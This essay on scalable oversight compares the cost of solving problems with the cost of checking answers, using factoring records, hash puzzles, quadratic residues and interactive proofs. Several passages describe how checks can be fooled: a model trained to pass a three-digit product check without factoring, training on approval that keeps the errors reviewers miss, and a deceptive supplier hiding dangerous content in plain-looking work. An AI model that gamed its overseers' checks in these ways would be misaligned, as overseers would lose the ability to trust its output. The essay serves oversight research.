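# Cheap checks for cryptographic answers and costly checks for scientific, strategic and code-review judgments

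## Two costs: finding an answer and checking it

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Much of it depends on how hard an answer is to check, which is separate from how hard it was to find. Suppose a model gives someone two 1,000-digit primes as the factors of a number about 2,000 digits long. That person had practically no chance of finding the primes, but a computer can confirm them in a split second, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a short essay on such tasks, points out. Now suppose the model gives the same person a research finding, such as that a new training method makes language models more honest. The person could not have produced this either, but no quick calculation can confirm it. They can read the write-up, rerun some of the code and ask a colleague, and still believe something false.

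The solving cost, S(d), is the work needed to find a right answer to a problem of difficulty d. The checking cost, V(d), is the work needed to tell whether a given answer is right. The overseer, a person or a weaker AI system, does the checking with a limited budget B. For the factors, S(d) is enormous and V(d) is almost zero. For the research finding, S(d) might be some months of work, while V(d) could be an afternoon, or more than the original project if the only sure check is to run a larger study. Measuring everything in hours is a simplification, because B covers skill as well as time, and some overseers could not judge a proof in algebraic geometry however long they had.

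Oversight fails when V(d) exceeds B, though the overseer may at least notice, because the checking is unfinished when time runs out. It also fails when the overseer settles for a quicker check that fits within B but passes too many wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that a check passes as right is its false-accept rate, and a rate that looks tolerable can still be too high. If a check passes every right answer and one in five wrong answers, and half of a model's answers are right, then one in six accepted answers is wrong. If the problems get harder and only a tenth of the answers are right, about 64 percent of accepted answers are wrong, even though the check's false-accept rate hasn't changed.

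In practice the check may well get worse. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Judging whether a photograph contains a bus meets only the first condition. Nobody can write down the exact rule, but people answer reliably and a model can learn from their answers. Judging whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe also lacks clear criteria, and people may confidently agree on the wrong answer.

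A reader's comment on the forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* separates tasks that are merely expensive to verify from the other kinds, and predicts that AI will automate the expensive ones much sooner. That seems right, because a big enough organisation can raise its budget B to cover a checking cost V(d) that is large but finite. More money does not obviously help when a check errs in the same direction every time, since having ten people perform it does not remove the error.

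### The experimenter's problem

Besides the model and the overseer, an experiment on oversight needs an experimenter who knows the true answers. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the overseer was right to accept the model's output. For many problems, getting those answers only takes money. The speaker in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that researchers can currently pay people to supply answers, but that this will eventually stop working. When ordinary problems are too hard for even the best humans, nobody can label them, and the experimenter doesn't know the answers any more than the overseer does.

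In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 talk from his time as an alignment researcher at OpenAI, Jan Leike described three requirements for a good test task that are hard to meet together. The task should come from the real world, be difficult enough that people need help to evaluate answers, and have some ground truth so that the experimenter can tell whether the help worked. A task that meets the second requirement will usually fail the third. Leike's approach is to damage real answers on purpose and see whether the overseer notices.

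Bowkis and colleagues suggest two more designs. One uses tasks that a specialist can judge and a layperson cannot, and treats the specialist's verdict as the truth. The other uses research that people finished after the model's training data ends. Both are sensible but limited. Leike observed that experiments with specialists work only where there are specialists to trust, and finished research covers only what people have already worked out.

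A known-answer hardness ladder is a family of problems whose difficulty the experimenter can raise step by step, as far above human ability as they like, while always knowing the answers. The experimenter knows the answers because they build each problem from its answer, for example by picking two primes, multiplying them, and handing over only the product. A problem made this way is called a planted instance, and each level of difficulty is a rung. Going from 10-digit primes to 1,000-digit primes takes the experimenter very little extra work, but it changes finding the factors from trivial to hopeless for anyone given only the product.

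The ladder is appealing for anyone who wants to study superhuman systems before they have to rely on them, but it doesn't fully meet Leike's demands. Factoring is an artificial task, and Leike also asked for tasks on which evaluating is difficult, whereas factors are difficult to find but easy to check.

### The argument against cryptographic ladders

No single author has put this objection together. Its premises come from several places, and the last two steps are inferences from them.

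1. An overseer can rely on a check only if its cost fits within B and its false-accept rate is low.
2. On a ladder of cryptographic puzzles such as factoring, S(d) rises steeply from rung to rung while V(d) stays tiny. This is the asymmetry that *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes, and the security of the internet depends on it.
3. The worry behind oversight research concerns V(d). Leike draws it as a graph on which the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do keeps climbing, and the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not climb with it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which people's verdicts are wrong in a consistent direction.
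4. An experiment on a cryptographic ladder therefore raises a cost that the worry is not about, and holds the other one far below B on every rung.
5. So success on such a ladder, however high, may be no evidence at all that oversight will work where V(d) is above B.

Step 5 uses the word "may" because an experimenter could forbid the overseer to multiply and keep the quick check for scoring. The overseer would then face answers that are hard to judge, while the experimenter would still know the truth. The experimenter could also drop the overseer, train a model on the low rungs of the ladder and test it on the high ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on that task. A ladder removes this obstacle, but only for the problems on it. It cannot by itself show whether a model that copes with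 longer numbers would also cope with harder research judgments.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the more easily a task's answers can be verified, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. If Wei is even roughly right, AI systems will look most impressive on easily checked tasks, where there was little doubt that people could oversee them, and evidence from these tasks will accumulate whether or not it is relevant.

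### Leike's case that evaluation is easier than generation

Leike starts from a much more hopeful view. In his 2023 talk, he presented "evaluation is easier than generation" as a general principle that holds across many domains, including academic research. If he is right, checking takes less work than solving nearly everywhere, and factoring is an extreme case of a common pattern.

Most of his examples come from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match and who is playing well, though few of them could play at that level. Without that ability, there would be no professional athletes. Shoppers can work out which smartphone they prefer far more easily than they could build one. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if someone else points to the line and names an input that breaks it, confirming the bug is quick.

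He also appeals to computer science, which formalizes the idea. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate (extra information, such as a worked solution) that a computer can check within such a time bound. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quick checks have no quick solution, but nobody has proved it.

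In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Checking one proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, which a computer can do quickly.

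Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture about how slow such searches must be, then raised it a point when AI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not guarantee that any particular puzzle is hard, and factoring could still turn out to be easy. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) report that their unreleased models have found weaknesses that had always existed in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. So S(d) for a cryptographic rung is the work needed to find an answer by the best method known so far. A better method would lower the rung but would not make its answers harder to check.

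The larger problem with relying on P ≠ NP is that NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, as the short forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out. The conjecture therefore implies that some of these problems are hard to solve, not that checking is usually easy. As a counterexample from outside NP, the post notes that anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

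The discussion under the post is more useful than the counterexample. One commenter, defending checking, replies that an overseer who gets a program too obscure to check can send it back and ask for a plainer one. A sceptic answers that this works badly against a supplier who is trying to fool the overseer, because that supplier's dangerous program will look plain. The two also disagree about everyday cases. The sceptic argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The defender accepts this, but thinks that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. Much of the dispute is thus about how low the false-accept rate has to be, which surely depends on what happens after a wrong acceptance.

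Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. In the talk he allowed for some in cryptography, and he said he did not know whether anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good. He makes his case at greater length in the December 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label claims without expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood the market. In the terms used above, the buyer's V(d) exceeds B. Leike also warns that answers built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones.

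The essay's most quantitative evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. He finds this incredibly high, but it is less striking compared with chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because both committees can miss the same error. Leike claims only that evaluation is easier for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

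But suppose Leike is right, and checking research always takes about an eightieth of the time it takes to produce. Then a 1,000-hour paper needs 12 hours of review, and a result that would have taken people a million hours needs 12,000, or about six years of one reviewer's working life. The principle holds in both cases, but the overseer could not finish the second review. Leike's claim compares V(d) with S(d), whereas oversight depends on how V(d) compares with B. *Note on something from the superalignment section*, a forum comment on plans to automate alignment research, similarly grants that evaluation is very likely somewhat easier, but treats the claim that it is easier by enough to matter as a separate one.

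Leike recognized this, as his graph of stagnating human evaluation shows. He proposes giving the overseer an AI assistant. People first train assistants on tasks that they can judge reliably alone, then use those assistants to judge harder tasks, and repeat. In the software case, the assistant finds the bug and the person only has to confirm it, which makes checking manageable again. A report that there are no bugs is harder to confirm. Leike recognized the general problem, which is that the overseer has to know which tasks the assistant can be trusted on, but he did not know how to do that in practice.

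## Factoring and hash preimages: answers that anyone can check

The simplest way to factor 8051 is to divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The twenty-third division, by 83, is the first to leave no remainder, and it gives 8051 = 83 × 97. Checking this answer takes one multiplication. For a four-digit number, the gap between the work of solving and the work of checking is small.

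A quicker way to find these factors is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This takes one step instead of 23 because the two primes are close together. The same multiplication confirms the answer whichever method someone used to find it.

### How the gap widens

The best published methods for factoring a large number N still look for two squares, but the difference between the squares only has to be a multiple of N. If x² − y² is a multiple of N, then x − y often shares a factor with N, which a computer can extract quickly. The number field sieve is the fastest published method for large numbers of this kind. It builds the two squares from a huge number of relations, which are equations involving numbers that break up into small primes. A single relation rarely supplies a square, but some combinations do (neither 6 nor 54 is a square, but 6 × 54 = 18²).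 Finding a combination that works means solving an enormous system of linear equations.

The number of steps is roughly

$$\exp\left(\left((64/9)^{1/3}+o(1)\right)(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

where ln is the natural logarithm and o(1) stands for a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Since ln N is proportional to the number of digits, the cube root keeps the exponent growing more slowly than the digit count. The running time still outgrows every fixed power of the digit count. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes only n² single-digit products, and faster methods exist. Going from an 896-bit number to a 2,048-bit one therefore makes the multiplication about five times longer. By the sieve formula, it makes finding the factors about 35 billion times longer, which is also the estimate on the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*.

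Two records from September 2026 illustrate the effort involved. Both concern RSA numbers, products of two large primes that the company RSA Security published as challenges. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. The previous record, RSA-250, had stood since February 2020, according to Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in a catalogue of notable primes. The entry prints only the larger factor, but dividing RSA-260 by it gives the other.

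kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary of Lu's technical report, puts the whole computation at about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU is a graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations in parallel). Collecting relations took 3,813 of those days and yielded 8.3 billion distinct ones. The system of equations had about 656 million rows. Lu estimated the cost at 414,000 dollars, though with many GPUs working at once the main computation took only about two weeks. Cognition's coding agents, called Devin, helped to write and tune the GPU code. The algorithm was the familiar sieve, but Lu reckoned that collecting relations had become about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice.

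Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, again with existing software adapted for GPUs. That is 2.2 times the effort for RSA-260, which is close to the 2.6 predicted by the sieve formula, given that the teams used different code. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, writes that 2,048-bit numbers are still out of reach of ordinary computers.

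Checking the second record takes almost no computation. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) contains little more than the number and its two 135-digit factors. A computer that handles 64 bits at a time can confirm the product with 49 multiplications and some additions, in well under a microsecond. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so the product must end in 391, as the number RSA-896 does.

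People could accept Lu's factors without knowing how he had found them. At first he gave almost no details, apart from a remark about "good old paper and pencil" that Scientific American thought might be a joke. The magazine presumed that he had tried random primes until one divided evenly, which would have been hopeless with 130-digit primes. Lu published his real method on 9 September, so for six days people could be certain of the factors even though the magazine was wrong about how he had found them.

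The table compares these cases with some smaller ones. Stamm-Wilbrandt timed the factoring of the numbers with 59 to 110 digits on a single desktop processor. The last column gives the number of single-digit products needed to multiply the two factors by long multiplication.

| Number | Finding the factors | Checking them | Source for the finding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits (8051) | 23 trial divisions | 4 products | worked above |
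| 59 digits | 1 second | about 900 | Stamm-Wilbrandt |
| 79 digits | 70 seconds | 1,600 | Stamm-Wilbrandt |
| 100 digits | 1.5 hours | 2,500 | Stamm-Wilbrandt |
| 110 digits | 13.7 hours | about 3,000 | Stamm-Wilbrandt |
| 260 digits (862 bits) | 13 GPU-years | 16,900 | kjfriedo |
| 270 digits (896 bits) | 30 GPU-years | about 18,200 | Eisele |
| 617 digits (2,048 bits) | about a trillion GPU-years | about 95,000 | extrapolated with the ratio in *Is RSA broken?* |

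### Hashes and an exact difficulty dial

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output that looks random. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits. Changing one letter of the input produces an output that looks unrelated to the original, and nobody knows a practical way to find a preimage, which is an input that produces a given output.

A puzzle-maker can ask for a partial match, meaning an input whose hash begins with k chosen bits. Each try succeeds with probability $1/2^k$, so the solver needs about $2^k$ tries on average. For any k, the checker evaluates the hash once and looks at the first k bits.

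A GPU that tries ten billion inputs a second needs about a ten-thousandth of a second at k = 20, which takes about a million tries. At k = 60 it needs about 3.7 years, and at k = 256, where the whole output has to match, roughly $4 \times 10^{59}$ years. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the experimenter can set the difficulty much more precisely than with factoring. Adding 34 bits to a hash puzzle multiplies the work by 17 billion, while the 34 extra bits between the September factoring records little more than doubled it.

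Cryptographers often put both kinds of puzzle on one scale. *New RSA number factored*, a blog post on Lu's record, rates an 862-bit RSA key as equivalent to a 74-bit secret key, which would take about $2^{74}$ guesses to exhaust. But in 4,900 days, the GPU just described would try only about $2^{62}$ hash inputs, several thousand times fewer. The comparison is loose because trying a key and trying a hash input are different operations, but it suggests that an experimenter should time the rungs where possible rather than rely on a conversion table.

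### Planting the answer

According to Scientific American, RSA Security made its challenge numbers, first published in 1991, by multiplying secret primes, so they are planted instances. An experimenter can plant a hash puzzle in the same way, by picking a random input, computing its hash and handing over only the output. This also guarantees that a full 256-bit puzzle has a solution, whereas an output picked at random might have no matching input.

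It is safer to score answers to a planted hash problem by running the hash than by comparing them with the planted input. Several inputs may produce the same output, so the comparison could reject a right answer. The planted answer also has to be random enough, since a rung can have as many digits as RSA-2048 and still be trivial. PostQuantum's *First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 by Quantum Computer?* describes a case in which researchers factored 2,048-bit numbers whose two primes were almost identical, in one example differing by 6. The trick that cracked 8051 works at once on that example, because the number is 9 less than a perfect square.

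Planting hard problems depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. More exactly, a function f is hard to invert if every efficient algorithm, given only f(x) for a random input x, has a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate, and so is hashing, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

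Planting hard problems requires a one-way function. Suppose the experimenter's program takes random bits r and produces a problem together with its right answer, and let f(r) be the problem alone. Anyone who could invert f could find random bits that lead to the problem, rerun the program on them and read off a right answer. So if the problems are hard to solve, f must be hard to invert, which makes it one-way. Conversely, any one-way function f can be used to plant problems. The experimenter chooses x, publishes f(x) and asks for an input that produces it.

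P ≠ NP would not guarantee that anyone can produce hard problems along with their answers. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo set out the possibilities in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), using a story about the mathematician Gauss. As a schoolboy, Gauss is supposed to have added the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly, spoiling his teacher's plan to keep the class busy. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher wants revenge, so he needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer he can show the class afterwards.

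Suppose a teacher wants a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer the teacher knows and the class can check. Whether he can get one depends on which of five worlds he lives in. In Algorithmica, P = NP or something close to it holds, so Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the class could check. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one may take the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but there are no one-way functions, so he can't produce their answers either. In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so he can choose the answer first and create the problem from it. Cryptomania adds public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret in public, so the teacher and a pupil can agree on a problem and its answer aloud in front of Gauss, who still can't solve it.

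A ladder that stays hard for every efficient solver can exist only in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Most cryptographers believe that we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has ruled out the other four worlds. Someone who wants hard research questions with known answers is in a position more like Pessiland, because there are plenty of hard questions but no general way to start with an answer and construct a hard question from it.

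Many experiments can use easier problems. If the solver is a person with a pencil, factoring a 59-digit number is hard enough, although a desktop computer does it in a second. At this level of difficulty, the experimenter can measure how much work solving takes and doesn't need to trust a conjecture. The conjectures matter for problems harder than any that anyone has solved.

### Withholding the check

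An overseer who can multiply can check a factorization without help, so any test of oversight that uses factoring problems must allow only the experimenter to do the multiplication.

Preventing an overseer from checking a factorization is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model proposes 8051 = 87 × 93. The product is actually 8091, which has the right last digit and is about the right size. An overseer who is forbidden to multiply could still compare remainders after division by 9. 87 × 93 leaves 0 and 8051 leaves 5, so the answer is wrong. This test takes little effort even on 135-digit numbers, and it catches most wrong answers. To prevent such checks, the experimenter would have to forbid nearly all arithmetic. If the overseer is an AI system, the experimenter would also have to remove its access to a computer and perhaps limit how much it can calculate in its written reasoning. Hash puzzles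 avoid this problem because there is no known shortcut for distinguishing a near miss from a random guess.

Suppose the experimenter manages to withhold the check. The overseer then cannot tell whether two 135-digit numbers are the factors of RSA-896. This resembles judging work beyond their ability, because they don't know the answer. But the overseer also knows that they don't know, and no string of digits looks more convincing than another. A mistaken research finding can come with a familiar method, tidy graphs and a conclusion that the reader already half believed. Bowkis and colleagues worry about cases like this. Withholding the check keeps the overseer from knowing the answer, but it doesn't give them misleading reasons to believe a wrong one.

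An experimenter could try to reintroduce some persuasion by letting the model describe how it found the factors. Some overseers would surely believe a false story, and the experimenter could count how many. But they would be judging the model's honesty about its work, as Lu's readers judged his claim about paper and pencil. They would not need persuading about the factors, which they could check by multiplying.

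It may be more useful to give the overseer a deliberately weak check. The overseer would compare only the last three digits of the product, and a model would be trained to win the overseer's approval. Among random wrong pairs of odd numbers that don't end in 5, about one in 400 would pass. But a model can pass every time without factoring anything, by picking any such number as the first factor and working out which three-digit ending the second one needs. This would be an easy way to study how training exploits a gap in a check, which is one of the things Bowkis and colleagues fear. The gap is artificial, though, and the experimenter knows exactly where it is. Nobody has a list like that of the errors research reviewers overlook, so we would learn little about how to patch peer review from patching the three-digit check.

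Some cryptographic questions have no public check, so experimenters don't need to withhold one. A quick check also does no harm in experiments that have no overseer and test only how far training generalizes to harder questions.

### When the puzzle turns out to be easier

The upper rungs are hard only if nobody finds a much better method, and that assumption weakened in 2026. Besides the tenfold saving behind Lu's record, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure against it. Savings like these make every rung somewhat easier but don't change the ladder much.

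A theoretical breakthrough can sound alarming but change little in practice. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held, roughly, that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October, as did OpenAI at almost the same time. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. A series of increasingly hard 3-SAT puzzles would lose a theoretical guarantee, but the puzzles small enough to use would be as hard as before.

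The same holds for factoring. Within days, *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) used the new counting technique to improve the proven bound for factoring without random choices from $N^{1/5+o(1)}$ to $N^{o(1)}$. This is a large theoretical advance, but it doesn't by itself make RSA numbers easier to factor, because the sieve formula above already has the form $N^{o(1)}$, although its derivation rests on unproven assumptions.

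The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December are harder to assess. The companies do not name the affected systems and are not publishing their methods. They say only that the new post-quantum standards (encryption designed to resist quantum computers), which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions to the US government's warning three days earlier. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advises readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. So outsiders cannot tell whether the hardest problems in a factoring ladder are still hard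 to solve. Publishing the solution to a hard public challenge would presumably prove the companies' discovery without revealing the method, but it would also show attackers where to look.

If factoring turned out to be easy, the experimenter's scores would still be correct, but the difficulty labels would have been wrong all along. The experimenter might conclude that a model had learned to do something no human could when it had only found the easy method. A human overseer who knew that method could solve the problem independently, so withholding the multiplication would no longer stop them from judging the model's answer.

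After December 2026, an unreleased model may have access to a method that an outside experimenter has never heard of. A model might also fail a rung only because it refuses to try, since both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. An experimenter can limit these errors by running the same test on puzzles with unrelated mathematics, such as factoring and hash preimages, and by treating a rung as hard only for the solvers and methods they have timed.

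## Cryptographic questions that cannot be checked without a secret

In his 2023 talk, Leike allowed for two cryptographic exceptions, encryption and signatures, to the rule that checking an answer is easier than producing it. He said it is much easier to encrypt something than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given scribble is your signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since only someone with the secret key can produce one but anyone can verify it. Leike thought the important question was whether the rule fails for anything people want to supervise.

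Anyone can check a digital signature, as with the answer to a factoring problem. But some cryptographic questions have answers that only the holder of a secret can check. The argument against cryptographic ladders assumed that V(d) stays tiny on every rung, so these questions weaken it.

### Squares modulo 21

Arithmetic modulo 21 keeps only the remainder after division by 21. For example, 5² is 25, which leaves remainder 4, so 4 is a square modulo 21. Of the twelve numbers below 21 that share no factor with 21 except 1, only 1, 4 and 16 are squares. The quadratic residuosity problem is to decide whether a given number is a square modulo N, where N is the product of two primes.

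A number is a square modulo 21 exactly when it is a square modulo both 3 and 7, so someone who knows that 21 = 3 × 7 can test each prime separately. For example, 4 is a square modulo both primes, while 5 is a square modulo neither. The test is quick even for a large prime p. A computer raises the number to the power (p − 1)/2 and divides by p, which leaves a remainder of 1 for a square and p − 1 for a non-square.

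A computer can find a number's Jacobi symbol modulo N without knowing N's two prime factors, using a method much like Euclid's algorithm for common divisors. The symbol is the product of the results for the two primes, counting a square as +1 and a non-square as −1. A symbol of −1 proves that the number is not a square modulo N, but +1 leaves the question open, because the number could be a square modulo both primes or modulo neither.

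| Numbers | Modulo 3 | Modulo 7 | Jacobi symbol | Square modulo 21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 16 | square | square | +1 | yes |
| 5, 17, 20 | non-square | non-square | +1 | no |
| 10, 13, 19 | square | non-square | −1 | no |
| 2, 8, 11 | non-square | square | −1 | no |

Anyone can list the squares modulo 21. But when N has 617 digits and a number's Jacobi symbol modulo N is +1, cryptographers believe that nobody without the factors of N can do much better than guess whether the number is a square modulo N. Nobody has proved this. It would be false if factoring were easy, so the disclosures of December 2026 cast some doubt on it. Even if factoring is hard, someone might find a way to recognize squares without the factors.

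An experimenter can generate these questions at any size with known answers. They choose two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 3 and 7, so that −1 is a non-square modulo their product and has Jacobi symbol +1. They then square a random number and flip a coin to decide whether to multiply the result by −1. Modulo 21, multiplying by −1 turns the squares 1, 4 and 16 into the non-squares 20, 17 and 5.

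All the questions about one N are also equally hard, so a solver cannot answer a few easy ones and fail the rest. Multiplying a number by a random square disguises it without changing the answer, and multiplying it by −1 reverses the answer. If a method were right on 51 percent of random questions, someone could run it on 10,000 disguised copies of a single question, and the majority answer would be right about 98 percent of the time.

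If the model answers only "square" or "non-square", an overseer who can tell whether it is right also knows the answer, so V(d) equals S(d). The experimenter then has a ladder of problems with known answers on which checking gets harder as fast as solving does, and there is no public check to withhold. The answers are difficult to evaluate, as Leike asks, but the task is not from the real world, which he also asks for.

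However, the model has to give its answer without supporting evidence, or the overseer could check it. A model could support the answer "square" with a square root, which the overseer could confirm by multiplying. It could support "non-square" by revealing the factors of N, and the overseer could then answer every question about that N without the model's help.

### Things that are easy to make and hard to recognize

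The discussion under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* contains two similar examples. One is recognizing a semiprime, a product of exactly two primes. Anyone can make a semiprime by multiplying two primes, but the only known way to recognize a large one is to factor it. For example, 8051 = 83 × 97 is a semiprime, but 8041 = 11 × 17 × 43 is not. Quick tests can show that a number with hundreds of digits is composite, but not how many prime factors it has.

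In the other example, the question is whether a string is the hash of a prime number. Anyone can make such a string by picking a prime and hashing it, but someone given only the string would have to invert the hash to recognize it. The commenter who suggested this noted that the primes need a size limit, since otherwise nearly every string might be the hash of some prime. There are about $2^{193}$ primes below $2^{200}$, so with that limit and SHA-256, a random output has about one chance in $2^{63}$ of being the hash of a prime. An experimenter could therefore use random outputs as the "no" cases and almost never mislabel one.

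A model could prove whether a number is a semiprime by including its factors in the answer. It could also prove that a string is the hash of a prime by including the prime, but nobody knows a short certificate that a string is not such a hash, and even the experimenter knows this only with overwhelming probability.

### Wentworth's thesis and the replies

John Wentworth thinks a great deal depends on whether checking is easy in general. In his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he tries to identify his main disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, which would imply that delegating work is viable in general.

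Several replies to the first post dispute whether its example, a program that halts, supports its thesis. One commenter points out that "generate" first means finding a solution to a given problem, but in the example it means making a problem that has a given solution. The same shift occurs in the semiprime example and in Leike's remark about encryption. All three compare the work of making a problem with the work of solving it, so they show that an experimenter can know more than an overseer, but not that a model's answer to someone else's question is harder to check than to find.

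In her reply, Vanessa Kosoy goes further, arguing that checking the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question is never harder than solving it if the checker is free to choose the method, because the checker can ignore any proof that came with the answer and solve the problem. V(d) is therefore at most about S(d), and a bare answer about squares reaches that limit. This bound is of little help to an overseer whose budget B is far below S(d), but it does mean that only problems that are hard to solve can have answers that are hard to check.

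Another reply is that the overseer should demand a proof along with the answer and reject any answer whose proof is too hard to follow. This extends the suggestion to send back obscure programs. One commenter notes that websites already do something similar. Because it is hard to verify that a user's HTML is harmless, most sites accept only simpler formats such as Markdown. This makes checking manageable but limits what users can write. An overseer who applied the same rule to research would have to reject some correct findings because nobody had found a simple enough argument for them.

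Pointing to a flaw in a plan proves that the plan is flawed, but there is usually no comparable way to prove that a plan has no flaws. Complexity theorists draw a similar distinction between NP, where "yes" answers have certificates (proofs that can be checked quickly), and co-NP, where "no" answers do. One commenter gives the example of whether a plan is free of a hidden message that would end the world. Showing someone the plan does not settle this, even if there is no message.

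The defender of checking, like Leike, relies on AI assistants to point out flaws for people to confirm. A commenter asks how this could be enough, since people can fix each problem the assistant reports and still have no grounds to believe that none remain. When an assistant reports no flaws, that is evidence that there are none only if it usually finds the flaws that exist, so somebody has to measure how often it does. Leike's method of deliberately damaging answers is one way to do this.

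The sceptic also doubts that people can always confirm a flaw once someone points it out, arguing that juries are unreliable even though they hear lawyers attack each other's arguments. This is weak evidence because, as another commenter replies, courts may explain the criteria badly, or jurors may ignore them.

### Checking by asking questions

The claim that 5 is a non-square modulo 21 is also a claim of absence, because it means no number has a square that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. A model can prove this without revealing the factors of 21 if the overseer can ask it questions.

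The overseer secretly picks a random number r that shares no factor with 21 and flips a coin. On heads they send the model r², and on tails 5r², both modulo 21. With r = 4, these are 16 and 17. The model must identify how the coin landed. Since 5 is a non-square modulo 21, the number sent is a square on heads and a non-square on tails. A model that has the factors of 21 can use them to determine which it received.

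Suppose instead that the model falsely claims that 4 is a non-square. The overseer sends r² on heads and 4r² on tails. Each is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 16. If the model receives 16, it could be 4² or 4 × 2². The number contains no information about the coin, so the model can only guess, however powerful it is. Its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The overseer only needs to multiply, flip coins and keep the results hidden.

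Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning a cheating prover will almost always fail to convince the verifier of a false one. If the experimenter chose the primes as above, −x is a non-square whenever x is a square, so the overseer can test a claim that x is a square by playing the same game with −x. To keep checking hard on this ladder, the experimenter must therefore forbid follow-up questions as well as certificates.

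An audience member at Leike's talk described the surprising discovery, around 1990, that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a prover could convince someone that White has a winning position in chess, even if that person had no idea how to win from it. The audience member had tried and failed to find an analogy for overseeing AI, because the proof works by translating the problem into statements about polynomials.

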